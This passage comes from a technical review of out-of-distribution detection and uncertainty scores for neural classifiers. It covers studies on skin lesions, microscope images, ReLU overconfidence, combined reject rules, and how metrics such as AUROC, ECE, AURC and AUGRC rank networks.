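But contamination cannot explain most of the misses. Only 2.5% of the images in the widely used iNaturalist plant collection contained a familiar object, but Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 missed 70% of its iNaturalist images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also assembled a clean collection, NINCO, by checking each of its 5,879 images by hand. Many of the eleven detection methods they tested on it did not consistently improve on the top softmax probability. When they added simple synthetic images, like those a camera fault might produce, surprisingly many methods struggled, particularly those that did well on ordinary photographs.

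### A new filament in an electron microscope

Detection also varies a great deal in applied work. Zhang, Kailkhura and Han (2020), in *Leveraging Uncertainty from Deep Learning for Trustworthy Materials Discovery Workflows*, trained networks on 59,690 electron microscope images of crystals of the explosive TATB. The crystals came from 30 batches made under different conditions, and the networks had to identify the batch shown in each image. The team computed predictive entropy from a single network, from Monte Carlo dropout with 16 runs and from a deep ensemble of 16 networks.

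The most realistic test used images taken after someone replaced the microscope's filament. These looked different from earlier images even though the brightness and contrast settings had not changed. On one batch, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 70.4% for the single network, from 92.1% to 73.1% for dropout and from 89.5% to 70.9% for the ensemble. Only the ensemble's entropy helped distinguish the new images from the old. A laboratory relying on the other two scores would have had little warning that its error rate had risen.

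The team also tested the methods on TATB made or ground in ways not included in the training data. For these novel classes, all three methods had AUROCs above 0.7, which the researchers call acceptable. But if the scores followed bell curves, a method with an AUROC of 0.7 would miss about 82% of the new materials when set to flag 5% of the familiar ones.

Even plainly different inputs are not always easy to flag. The final test used everyday photographs from CIFAR-10, converted to the microscope's format. The ensemble separated these from the crystal images almost perfectly, but dropout had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, because its predictions of the explosive's batch were generally more certain for the photographs than for real crystals.

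The ensemble's entropy rose steadily from the new filament to the new materials to the photographs. The researchers suggest using the entropy level to decide whether to add an input to the training data, test the material or discard the image. However, they compared only one example of each kind of shift.

### Skin lesions compared with moles and with melanomas

Detection can also depend on which familiar inputs the novel ones are compared with. The skin network was less confident on keratoses than on moles, but about as confident on keratoses as on melanomas. Young and colleagues compared the network's confidence on different conditions with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks the images of two groups together. Its statistic is a rescaled AUROC, so this is in effect a test of whether the novelty AUROC differs from 0.5.

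In the comparisons with melanomas, the P-values were 0.754 for actinic keratosis and 0.480 for seborrheic keratosis, both above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. This doesn't prove that either AUROC was exactly 0.5, especially for actinic keratosis, which had only 132 images.

A single AUROC for all familiar lesions would combine the comparisons with moles and with melanomas. Moles are much more common than melanomas, so in most clinics the figure would mainly reflect the comparison with moles, which is easier, and could look good. But a threshold that flagged half of the keratoses would also flag roughly half of the melanomas. A doctor should see those melanomas anyway, but couldn't tell from the flags which lesions were of a kind the network wasn't trained on.

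### The color of an artifact

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that for some artifacts, inputs that differ more from the training data are harder to flag rather than easier. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using photographs without ink marks, rulers or color charts. They then tested 40 detection methods on photographs with ink or color charts, which they had sorted by color.

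Most methods were better at catching artifacts colored like a skin lesion, such as red ink, than black, green or purple ones. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

To check that color was responsible, the researchers digitally recolored the charts without changing their texture. Most methods again did better on the lesion-like colors. The researchers also trained networks to recognize enlarged hearts, which appear as bright areas on chest X-rays, and added small squares to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they trained new networks on images with darkened hearts, dark squares became easier to detect. Detection therefore depends on both the artifact and the features the network has learned.

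Scores based on features lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the artifact's color did not resemble a lesion, compared with 1.5 points for scores based on the network's output. Even in these unfavorable colors, the best feature score for color charts had an AUROC of about 0.96, while no output score exceeded 0.77, so the smaller drop doesn't make output scores the better choice. For ink in unfavorable colors, none of the 40 methods exceeded 0.75. These figures are optimistic because they use the best settings found for each method.

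Artifacts that are hard to detect can still lower the network's accuracy, which fell by 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. Randomly varying the colors during training did not reliably improve detection, and strong variation reduced ordinary accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the most color-sensitive directions from the features worked better for several methods, but developers need examples of artifacts to find those directions.

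### Models trained on undisclosed data

The researchers in the studies so far could separate familiar from novel inputs because they knew the networks' training data. Companies train large language and vision-language models on vast datasets they often don't disclose, so outsiders can't tell whether an input is novel to the model. Anthony and colleagues left such models out of their comparison because the training data probably included the test images or similar ones.

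This also makes good detection results harder to interpret. In Galil and colleagues' study, the best version of the vision-language model CLIP detected novel classes better than 96% of the other networks did. It had no special training on the ImageNet classes, and users can change its list of known classes by changing the names. But CLIP had probably seen many of the "novel" objects during training. The result shows that it can often tell when an object is missing from a list, which may be a different skill from noticing something it has never seen. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in ordinary classifiers. Those first trained on ImageNet-21k were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the same source, but were hardly more accurate.

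A model that answers in free text has no fixed list of classes, so it can answer correctly about something new. Users mostly need to know whether the answer is wrong or their question was unclear. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, give the example "Who won the race?" Even an expert reviewer could not answer this without knowing which race the user means.

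One method generates several possible clarifications of a question and compares the model's answers to them. Differences between these answers count as "specification uncertainty". If a question has two equally likely meanings and the model assigns probability 1 to a different answer for each, the total entropy is 0.693, and all of it would disappear once the user clarified which meaning they intended.

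Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on passages from which they had deleted the key information, and on questions with several meanings. Specification uncertainty detected the incomplete passages with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 and the ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67. Epistemic uncertainty, which researchers often use to detect OOD inputs, was near chance at 0.44 to 0.55. The uncertainty that remained after clarification was better for predicting wrong answers to clear questions, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.81. A system might therefore need one score to decide when to ask the user and another to decide when to ask an expert.

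Many companies also withhold the probabilities behind a model's answers, so users can't compute most of the scores described earlier. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) instead uses the evidence a model shows for its answer. The model answers a question about an image and returns the parts it zoomed in on. A smaller model then estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the first model looked in the right place and whether the answer fits what is visible there. The confidence score is a weighted sum of these estimates.

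The smaller model was trained only on answers from an open model called Pixel-Reasoner, then applied to two proprietary models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The five test sets differed from the training questions. The table shows the largest share of questions that each model could answer while keeping its error rate within a limit. The right-hand column shows the share that a perfect confidence score would allow, calculated from Gemini's accuracy.

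| Question set | Error limit | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (small details in large photographs) | 5% | 23.1% | 95.0% | 99% |
| HR-Bench-8k (very large images) | 1% | 8.0% | 14.4% | 91% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables, aerial images) | 5% | 1.7% | 12.2% | 67% |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 20% | 11.7% | 8.1% | 55% |
| AdVQA (questions written to fool models) | 10% | 8.2% | 33.3% | 90% |

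The 95% coverage on V* Bench is little evidence of how well the score works, because Gemini answered 94.3% of those questions correctly and had to decline very few to meet the error limit. On the other sets, coverage was far below what a perfect score would allow, though SIEVES still did better than the alternatives. For Gemini on MME-RealWorld-Lite, SIEVES reached 12.2% coverage, compared with 1.2% for a version of the smaller model trained only to predict correctness. Rodriguez and Rohrbach acknowledge that coverage remains low at strict error limits, so people would still have to handle most of the difficult questions.

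These coverage figures also depend on using the best threshold for each test set, which a user would not know in advance. In another test with o3, the researchers chose a threshold on questions like those in the training data and used it for all five test sets. They gave one point for a right answer, took away two for a wrong one and gave none for declining. SIEVES averaged 12.2 points per 100 questions, compared with 6.6 for the version trained only on correctness. On HR-Bench-8k it scored 17.9, but o3 was right on 82% of those questions and would have scored about 46 by answering all of them. The threshold was much too strict for that set, even though the confidence score was useful.

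## Why some novel inputs look certain to the network

Developers train a classifier to tell the known classes apart, which doesn't require it to recognize an input that belongs to none of them. Li and colleagues argue that this is why uncertainty scores miss so many novel inputs. If they are right, a better formula for the score will have limited benefit, because the network may lack the information that any formula would need.

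### Doubt about the class and doubt about the source

A network learns features that help it separate the known classes, because separating them lowers its training loss. The uncertainty score is calculated from those features or from the logits they produce. A softmax score measures how clearly the input favors one known class over the others, but detecting a novel input requires knowing whether it came from the same source as the training data. The score can therefore be high for a novel picture that clearly favors one class and low for an ambiguous picture from the training source.

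To study ambiguous familiar images, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs in which human annotators had found objects from several classes. A photograph of a desk might show both a keyboard and a mouse. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images, even though both came from the training source. The novelty AUROC for separating the ambiguous photographs from ImageNet-OOD images was only about 0.6. If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold that flagged 5% of the ambiguous photographs would miss about 90% of the novel ones.

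Networks can also assign novel images about the same confidence as familiar ones. The "striped" textures mentioned earlier are one example, though some of them show zebras, which the networks may have recognized. A small experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a network to tell automobiles from trucks and then tested it on images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence it had in real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate those dogs from the trucks.

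### Features the network never learned

A distance score can help only if the network has learned features that set the novel input apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The network had presumably never needed to learn to distinguish dogs from cats, since neither looks much like an airplane or a truck.

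The team also estimated how much information about novelty the features of larger networks contain. They trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and OOD features and tested it on others. Even with this help, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, and its AUROC for the largest network was more than five percentage points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this gap irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one can't.

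Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. Using OOD examples to select the most informative directions in the features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD collection were poor for others. With one network, choosing directions for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wild species.

Adding an "other" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. Combining a distance score with a softmax score helped some networks on textures but gave no consistent benefit on the other collections.

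### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks become more certain as inputs get further from their training data. The cause is a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which these networks apply to their internal values. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A network built from ReLUs and ordinary weighted sums divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between the logits change at a constant rate, so the top logit exceeds the others by more and more.

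Suppose the gap between two logits in this last region is 0.3x − 1, where x is the distance from the starting point. At a distance of 10, the gap is 2 and softmax gives the top class a probability of 88%. At 20, the gap is 5 and the probability is 99.3%. At 40, the gap is 11 and the probability is 99.998%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence approaches 100% in this way for almost every input, as long as no two logits have exactly the same slopes. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing the logits by 10 makes the gap between them grow a tenth as fast, but it still grows without limit.

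The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much the theorem matters in practice. They multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until each network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. They then moved the values back into the allowed range, and the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98% of these images.

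Values in medical records and scientific measurements often have no fixed limits, and a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit could be a thousand times too large. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that as a single measurement becomes extreme, the top probability, predictive entropy, variance and mutual information all settle at fixed levels, under a mild condition on the network's weights. This also holds for deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

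The fixed level of uncertainty isn't always low. Far from the training data, each member of an ensemble usually becomes certain of one class. If three members all choose the same class, the entropy and the mutual information are both zero. If they split two to one, both are 0.637, and the ensemble would probably flag the input. So whether the ensemble flags an extreme input depends on whether its members happen to choose different classes. In Ulmer and Cinà's illustrations, an ensemble trained to have more varied members had fewer large regions of constant uncertainty. Their proof doesn't cover GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU that many language models use.

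Other kinds of model, such as Gaussian processes, do become less certain far from the training data. A Gaussian process bases each prediction mainly on nearby training examples, so with none nearby it returns to its starting assumption. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared a Gaussian process with four neural methods, including a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. The data were artificial, with two measurements and two overlapping classes, so the correct probabilities were known everywhere. Far from the training data, the neural methods mostly gave one class a probability of about 1, with almost no uncertainty, while the Gaussian process gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty.

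In one of the datasets, the more cautious Gaussian process was less accurate than the networks at the edge of the data, where the networks' confident predictions happened to match the true probabilities. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a function whose output has upper and lower limits, only sometimes made the networks more uncertain far from the data. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their few simple datasets.

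Networks can also be overconfident about novel inputs that resemble their training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to be uncertain about noise, including the noise images that most misled the networks. For the CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the miss rate on house numbers from 78% to 12%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data, the miss rate only fell from 72% to 71%. A clinic is more likely to receive a photograph of an unfamiliar skin condition than an image of noise, so this training may fix the less important cases.

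People can also deliberately construct novel inputs that a network will classify with high confidence. Hein and colleagues altered noise images to raise networks' confidence, and ordinary networks then gave them an average confidence of about 100%, although the images still looked nothing like the training classes. A confidence threshold therefore offers little protection against someone trying to avoid review.

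### When more familiar data makes novel inputs look certain

Epistemic uncertainty can be low for novel inputs, even though it is supposed to measure what the model hasn't learned. A classifier's epistemic uncertainty is about which class to choose, and Li and colleagues point out that it shrinks as familiar data accumulates. With unlimited data from the training source, a Bayesian model would have almost no uncertainty about its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero for every input, including novel ones.

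The uncertainty about a weight typically shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, so a hundred times as many examples reduce it to about a tenth. The network uses the same weights to classify a keratosis as it does to classify a mole. Training on more photographs of moles and melanomas can therefore lower its uncertainty about keratoses, even though it has learned nothing about them.

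Li and colleagues took features from a trained network and added a Bayesian final layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they gave this layer more training examples, its range of plausible weights narrowed, so it came to resemble an ordinary layer with a single set of weights. It also got worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Grefsrud and colleagues saw something similar when they gave a Gaussian process two statistically identical classes. As the data increased, its uncertainty fell to almost zero everywhere, while its predicted probability stayed near 0.5.

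Deep ensembles may suffer less from this than a single Bayesian layer. Many different weights can let a deep network fit the familiar data about equally well but give different outputs on other inputs, so an ensemble's members can still disagree about novel inputs even after training on a great deal of data. That would fit the electron microscope study, where only the ensemble's entropy helped to detect images taken with the new filament. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this disagreement, though, and adding more familiar data tends to bring the members' predictions closer together.

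Epistemic scores can also work well in practice, at least in some tests. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, split mutual information into approximate contributions from each class. The sum of these contributions gave the highest AUROC in their OOD tests on clinical data and images. The method used to represent uncertainty about the weights mattered at least as much as the score computed from it. Li and colleagues accept that such scores can do reasonably well on benchmarks, so these results don't refute them. But the results do suggest that calling the whole premise "fundamentally flawed" goes too far, since the scores often rank inputs usefully.

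### Which failures matter for human review

Li and colleagues judge a score by whether it detects that an input came from a different source, but a clinic mainly wants to know whether the network's answer is wrong. The table compares the two standards for inputs that the system accepts without review.

| Accepted input | Error for the clinic? | Miss in an OOD test? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, classified correctly | No | No |
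| Familiar, misclassified | Yes | No |
| Covariate shift, classified correctly | No | Yes |
| Covariate shift, misclassified | Yes | Yes |
| Novel class | Yes | Yes |

In a clinic, flagging an ambiguous image of a familiar kind is often useful. If a lesion looks like both a melanoma and a mole, a doctor should see it, even though the flag would count as a false alarm in an OOD test. The AUROC of 0.6 for photographs with several objects is therefore a smaller problem for human review than for OOD detection.

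Accepting a shifted image may also be harmless, if the network classifies it correctly. Li and colleagues note that developers usually want a network to give the same answer when only the lighting or the scanner changes, and design it accordingly. The better they succeed, the less a change of scanner affects the predictions.

But a dog that the network confidently calls a truck is a failure by either standard. Li and colleagues' argument therefore holds only for novel classes with ordinary scores. These failures are also the hardest to fix, because nothing in the score indicates that anything is wrong.

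### A rule for both kinds of error

Chow's rule considers only errors among the known classes. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) credit Xia and Bouganis, as well as Franc and colleagues, with combining selective classification and OOD detection in one problem. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule for this combined problem.

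Suppose a wrong answer on a familiar input costs 1. Let C_in be the cost of rechecking a familiar input, C_ood the cost of rechecking an OOD input and C_miss the cost of accepting an OOD input. Let π be the share of all inputs that are OOD. The system should flag an input x when

$$r(x) + (C_{\text{miss}} - C_{\text{ood}}) \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} \;\ge\; C_{\text{in}}$$

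Here r(x) is the probability that the best available answer is wrong if the input is familiar. The last fraction, a density ratio, is how many times more common such an input is among OOD inputs than among familiar ones. If there are no OOD inputs, π is zero and only Chow's rule remains.

For example, suppose that any recheck carries a loss of 0.1 and accepting an OOD input carries a loss of 1. The network is 99% likely to be right about a particular image if it is familiar, so r(x) is 0.01 and Chow's rule would accept it. If 1% of inputs are OOD, the combined rule flags the image when the density ratio is at least 9.9. If 10% are OOD, a ratio of 0.9 is enough. Two clinics using the same network could therefore treat this image differently if its ratio is between 0.9 and 9.9, because the clinic with more OOD inputs would need to review it.

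In this example, rechecking costs the same for every input, and accepting an OOD input costs as much as any other error. Under these conditions, the rule flags an input when the total probability of an error, including the chance that the input is OOD, is at least as high as the cost of a recheck. This is the ordinary cost rule for a perfect reviewer, extended to cover novel inputs.

The rule applies the same penalty, C_miss, to every accepted OOD input. This penalty suits novel classes but is too strict for shifted images, which the network may classify correctly. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid errors should count only novel classes as OOD in this formula and include shifted images in its estimate of r(x).

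*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs cases in which Chow's rule fails completely. In one, all the known classes are equally likely, so the rule rejects every input, although the best rule accepts them all. In another, Chow's rule accepts every input, although the best rule rejects them all.

The paper also gives a practical version of the combined rule. It replaces the unknown quantities with two estimates and flags an input when

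$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,(1 - s_{\text{sc}}(x)) + \frac{c_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{ood}}(x)} \;>\; c_{\text{in}}$$

The score s_sc is the network's confidence, and s_ood estimates how much more common the input is among familiar data than among out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The constants c_in and c_out are the penalties for rejecting familiar inputs and accepting OOD ones. Because the two scores contribute separately, a very unfamiliar input can be flagged however confident the network is.

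These formulas are difficult to use because a clinic usually doesn't know how common novel inputs will be or what they will look like. It can estimate the costs of errors and rechecks and measure r(x) on labelled familiar images, but the density ratio depends on the distributions of both familiar and novel inputs. To use an energy or a Mahalanobis distance in the formulas, developers would have to convert it into a density ratio, which they can't do reliably without OOD examples.

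Recent unlabelled images from the clinic could help identify novel inputs. If a type of image is much more common there than in the training data, some images of that type are probably out-of-distribution. But a new camera would have the same effect, so this comparison can't distinguish a harmless shift from a novel class. And if the features of keratoses overlap with those of melanomas, a density ratio calculated from those features won't separate the two either.

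Modeling only the familiar data and flagging anything rare is not always the best way to detect OOD inputs. Li and colleagues show this with a simple example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and OOD values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging the values that are rarest among familiar data means flagging both very high and very low ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives about 0.92, the best possible result, because very low values such as −3 are even rarer among OOD data than among familiar data.

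The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted bell-shaped distributions to the features of ImageNet images, then deliberately made the fit worse. As the fit worsened, the model became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. Rarity also depends on what developers choose to count. If the familiar data contains equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 dog breeds and only 10 cat breeds, each dog breed is on average 100 times rarer than each cat breed, but developers wouldn't want to flag every dog.

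### OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty

Researchers often use OOD detection to test how well a method estimates epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues argue that this test measures something else. They define epistemic uncertainty as regret, which is how much more often the network is wrong than the best possible classifier. Suppose 60% of people label a blurry picture "cat" and 40% label it "dog". The best possible classifier answers "cat" and disagrees with 40% of people. A network that answers "dog" disagrees with 60%, so its regret is 20 percentage points.

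The best score for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is the density ratio, which doesn't depend on how good the network's answer is. A photograph from a new camera, for example, can have a high density ratio but no regret if the network classifies it correctly. For finding inputs with regret, the best score is the regret itself.

To see whether the difference matters in practice, the team tested 14 uncertainty methods on collections of images that several people had labelled. They ranked the methods by how well they found regret and, separately, by how well they detected OOD images. On CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near OOD images and 0.04 for far ones, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Chance differences between training runs can't explain such low correlations, because the regret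 rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.93. The two rankings agreed more closely on a collection of faces labelled by apparent age, with correlations of 0.64 for near OOD images and 0.47 for far ones.

The rankings for selective prediction, which measures errors on accepted inputs, were much closer to those for regret, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H. The researchers attribute this to the data, because most of the images with the most errors there also had the most regret. On another dataset, the correlation was only 0.25. The researchers used one network design for each dataset and treated the human labels as the true probabilities, so other designs or more labels could change the rankings.

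*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026) cites Li and colleagues in choosing to test its method with selective classification rather than OOD detection. The method represents uncertainty about ambiguous labels, so unfamiliar images would have been a poor test of it. For human review, selective classification on familiar images is also an incomplete test, because it includes no novel classes, and a method could rank first while still accepting every image of a novel class such as keratosis.

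## How accuracy and uncertainty are combined in one comparison

A developer choosing between trained networks has to consider how often each network is right and how well its uncertainty score picks out the wrong answers. Researchers have proposed several metrics for such comparisons, and different metrics can rank the same networks differently.

Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary networks that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Network A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95, even when it is wrong. Network B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

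An investor who follows B only when its confidence is 0.6 never acts on a wrong prediction. An investor who follows A can act on every prediction, but 5% of them will be wrong, and the investor can't tell which from A's confidence.

### Metrics that leave accuracy out

Error-ranking AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Novelty AUROC is calculated the same way, but compares OOD inputs with familiar ones. B has a perfect error-ranking AUROC of 1, and A has 0.5, which is no better than chance. This measure doesn't depend on the number of errors, so B's low accuracy doesn't lower its score.

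Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence differs from actual accuracy. Developers divide the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j} \frac{n_j}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_j - \text{conf}_j\right|$$

where n_j is the number of predictions in bin j, n is the total number, and acc_j and conf_j are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A's ECE is 0, because its predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and 95% of them are right. B's is 0.4, because predictions with a confidence of 0.6 are always right and those with 0.4 are always wrong.

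ECE doesn't directly include accuracy either. A network that is right 40% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.4 also has an ECE of 0. ECE also doesn't measure how useful the score is for flagging, since B's confidence is badly calibrated but separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

Averaging within a bin can also hide large errors. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on CIFAR-10. For predictions with confidence between 0.9 and 1, average confidence was within about 2 percentage points of accuracy. But for those between 0.90 and 0.91, accuracy was only 50%. Most predictions in the bin had confidence above 0.98, so they dominated the averages.

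### Metrics that include accuracy

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the penalty that developers minimise when they choose a temperature, the average of −ln p for the correct class. The Brier score uses squared differences instead:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{i,k} - y_{i,k})^2$$

Here p with subscripts i and k is the probability of class k for input i, and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both metrics improve when a network assigns higher probability to the correct classes, so they combine accuracy with the quality of the probabilities. They can't be used with energy or distance scores, which aren't probabilities.

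Coverage at a required accuracy is the largest share of a network's answers that can be accepted while keeping the accepted answers at least that accurate. It depends on both the network's accuracy and its uncertainty score. Even with a perfect uncertainty score, a network that is 85% accurate can cover at most 89% of inputs at a required accuracy of 95%.

AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. It depends strongly on the network's accuracy. If a score ranks predictions at random, the selective risk is the same at every coverage, so AURC equals the network's overall error rate. The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) also depends on accuracy.

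The table gives the results for both networks. The calculations of NLL and the Brier score split the probability not assigned to the predicted class evenly between the other two classes.

| Metric | Better when | Includes accuracy? | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-ranking AUROC | Higher | No | 0.5 | 1 |
| ECE | Lower | No | 0 | 0.4 |
| NLL | Lower | Yes | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Brier score | Lower | Yes | 0.096 | 0.54 |
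| AURC | Lower | Yes | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| AUGRC | Lower | Yes | 0.025 | 0.18 |
| Coverage at 99% accuracy | Higher | Yes | 0% | 40% |

Galil and colleagues print an AURC of 0.12 for B, but their own method gives about 0.23. A has the better value either way.

B is better on only two of the seven metrics, error-ranking AUROC and coverage at 99% accuracy. If the required accuracy were 95% instead of 99%, A could answer every input and B would still answer only 40% of them. Galil and colleagues also note that AUROC would not help with a task such as weather forecasting, where the network must answer every time and users need accurate probabilities. They conclude that the right metric depends on the task.

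### How AUGRC trades accuracy against ranking

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It uses generalized risk, the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. At 80% coverage, ResNet18 has a selective risk of 0.5%, so its generalized risk is 80% × 0.5% = 0.4%. AUGRC is the average generalized risk over all levels of coverage, and it has an exact formula:

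$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

Here acc is the network's accuracy and AUROC is its error-ranking AUROC. The result lies between 0 and 0.5, and lower is better.

To see where the formula comes from, pick two inputs at random and use the second one's confidence as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the system accepts the first input and gets it wrong. This can happen in two ways:

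- The network is wrong on the first input and right on the second, which has probability acc × (1 − acc). The first input then passes only if the wrong answer has the higher confidence, which has probability 1 − AUROC.
- The network is wrong on both, which has probability (1 − acc)². The first input then has the higher confidence half the time.

For A, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.025. For B, the first term is zero because its ranking is perfect, but the second is 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. A network with 40% accuracy can't get a good AUGRC even with a perfect ranking, because the average includes levels of coverage above 40%, where some of the accepted answers must be wrong.

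When accuracies are closer, a better ranking can make up for lower accuracy. Suppose one network has an accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.80, and another has an accuracy of 0.83 and an AUROC of 0.88. Their AUGRCs are 0.0368 and 0.0314, so the less accurate network is better by this metric. The two would tie if the less accurate network had an AUROC of about 0.842. At this level of accuracy, a gain of about four points of AUROC therefore offsets a loss of two percentage points of accuracy.

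### Why confident errors dominate AURC

AURC and AUGRC can rank the same systems differently because they give errors different weights. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that AURC is a weighted error rate. If G is the share of inputs whose confidence is no higher than that of a given wrong answer, that error has a weight of −ln(1 − G) in AURC and G in AUGRC.

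| Where the wrong answer ranks in confidence | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Top 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.999 |

Each weight applies to an error exactly at the edge of its group. An error at the edge of the top 0.1% counts ten times as much as one in the middle of the ranking under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC. AURC gives confident errors so much weight because it includes selective risk at very low coverage. If a system accepts only ten inputs and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 10%, even if it would make few errors among the next thousand.

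Traub and colleagues compared two networks on CIFAR-10, one trained with Deep Gamblers, a method that learns its own score for when to abstain, and one that used the entropy from Monte Carlo dropout. The Deep Gamblers network was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but it had the worse AURC. Only four of its 446 errors were among its most confident 27% of predictions, but those four had a large effect on its AURC. Both networks made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly have measured mistakes in the test data.

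The team also ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets with each metric, and the top three differed between the metrics on five of the datasets.

Giving confident errors a high weight makes sense if a system will accept only its most confident 5% of predictions, because only errors among those matter. But a clinic that plans to accept 70% of predictions has no reason to count the most confident errors several times as much as those in the middle of the confidence ranking, since it would accept both.

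### A real pair of networks

Galil and colleagues found a similar conflict among the 523 ImageNet networks they tested. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM. But the accuracy of its accepted answers never exceeded 95%, however few it accepted, whereas ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. A developer who needed 98% accuracy would have had to reject EfficientNet-V2-XL, even though it was better on both of the usual metrics.

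In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) replaced EfficientNet's confidence score without changing the trained network. With the original score, the top softmax probability, its selective risk rose when it accepted very few predictions. With the new score, it reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM with its ordinary score reached that error rate at only 36.2% coverage. The new score therefore made EfficientNet the better of the two for this purpose.

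The new score first subtracts the average logit from each logit. It then divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of all of them:

$$g(x) = \frac{\max_k (z_k - \bar z)}{\left(\sum_{k} |z_k - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

Developers choose the number p by trying several values on labelled images. A high p makes the score depend mainly on the largest logits.

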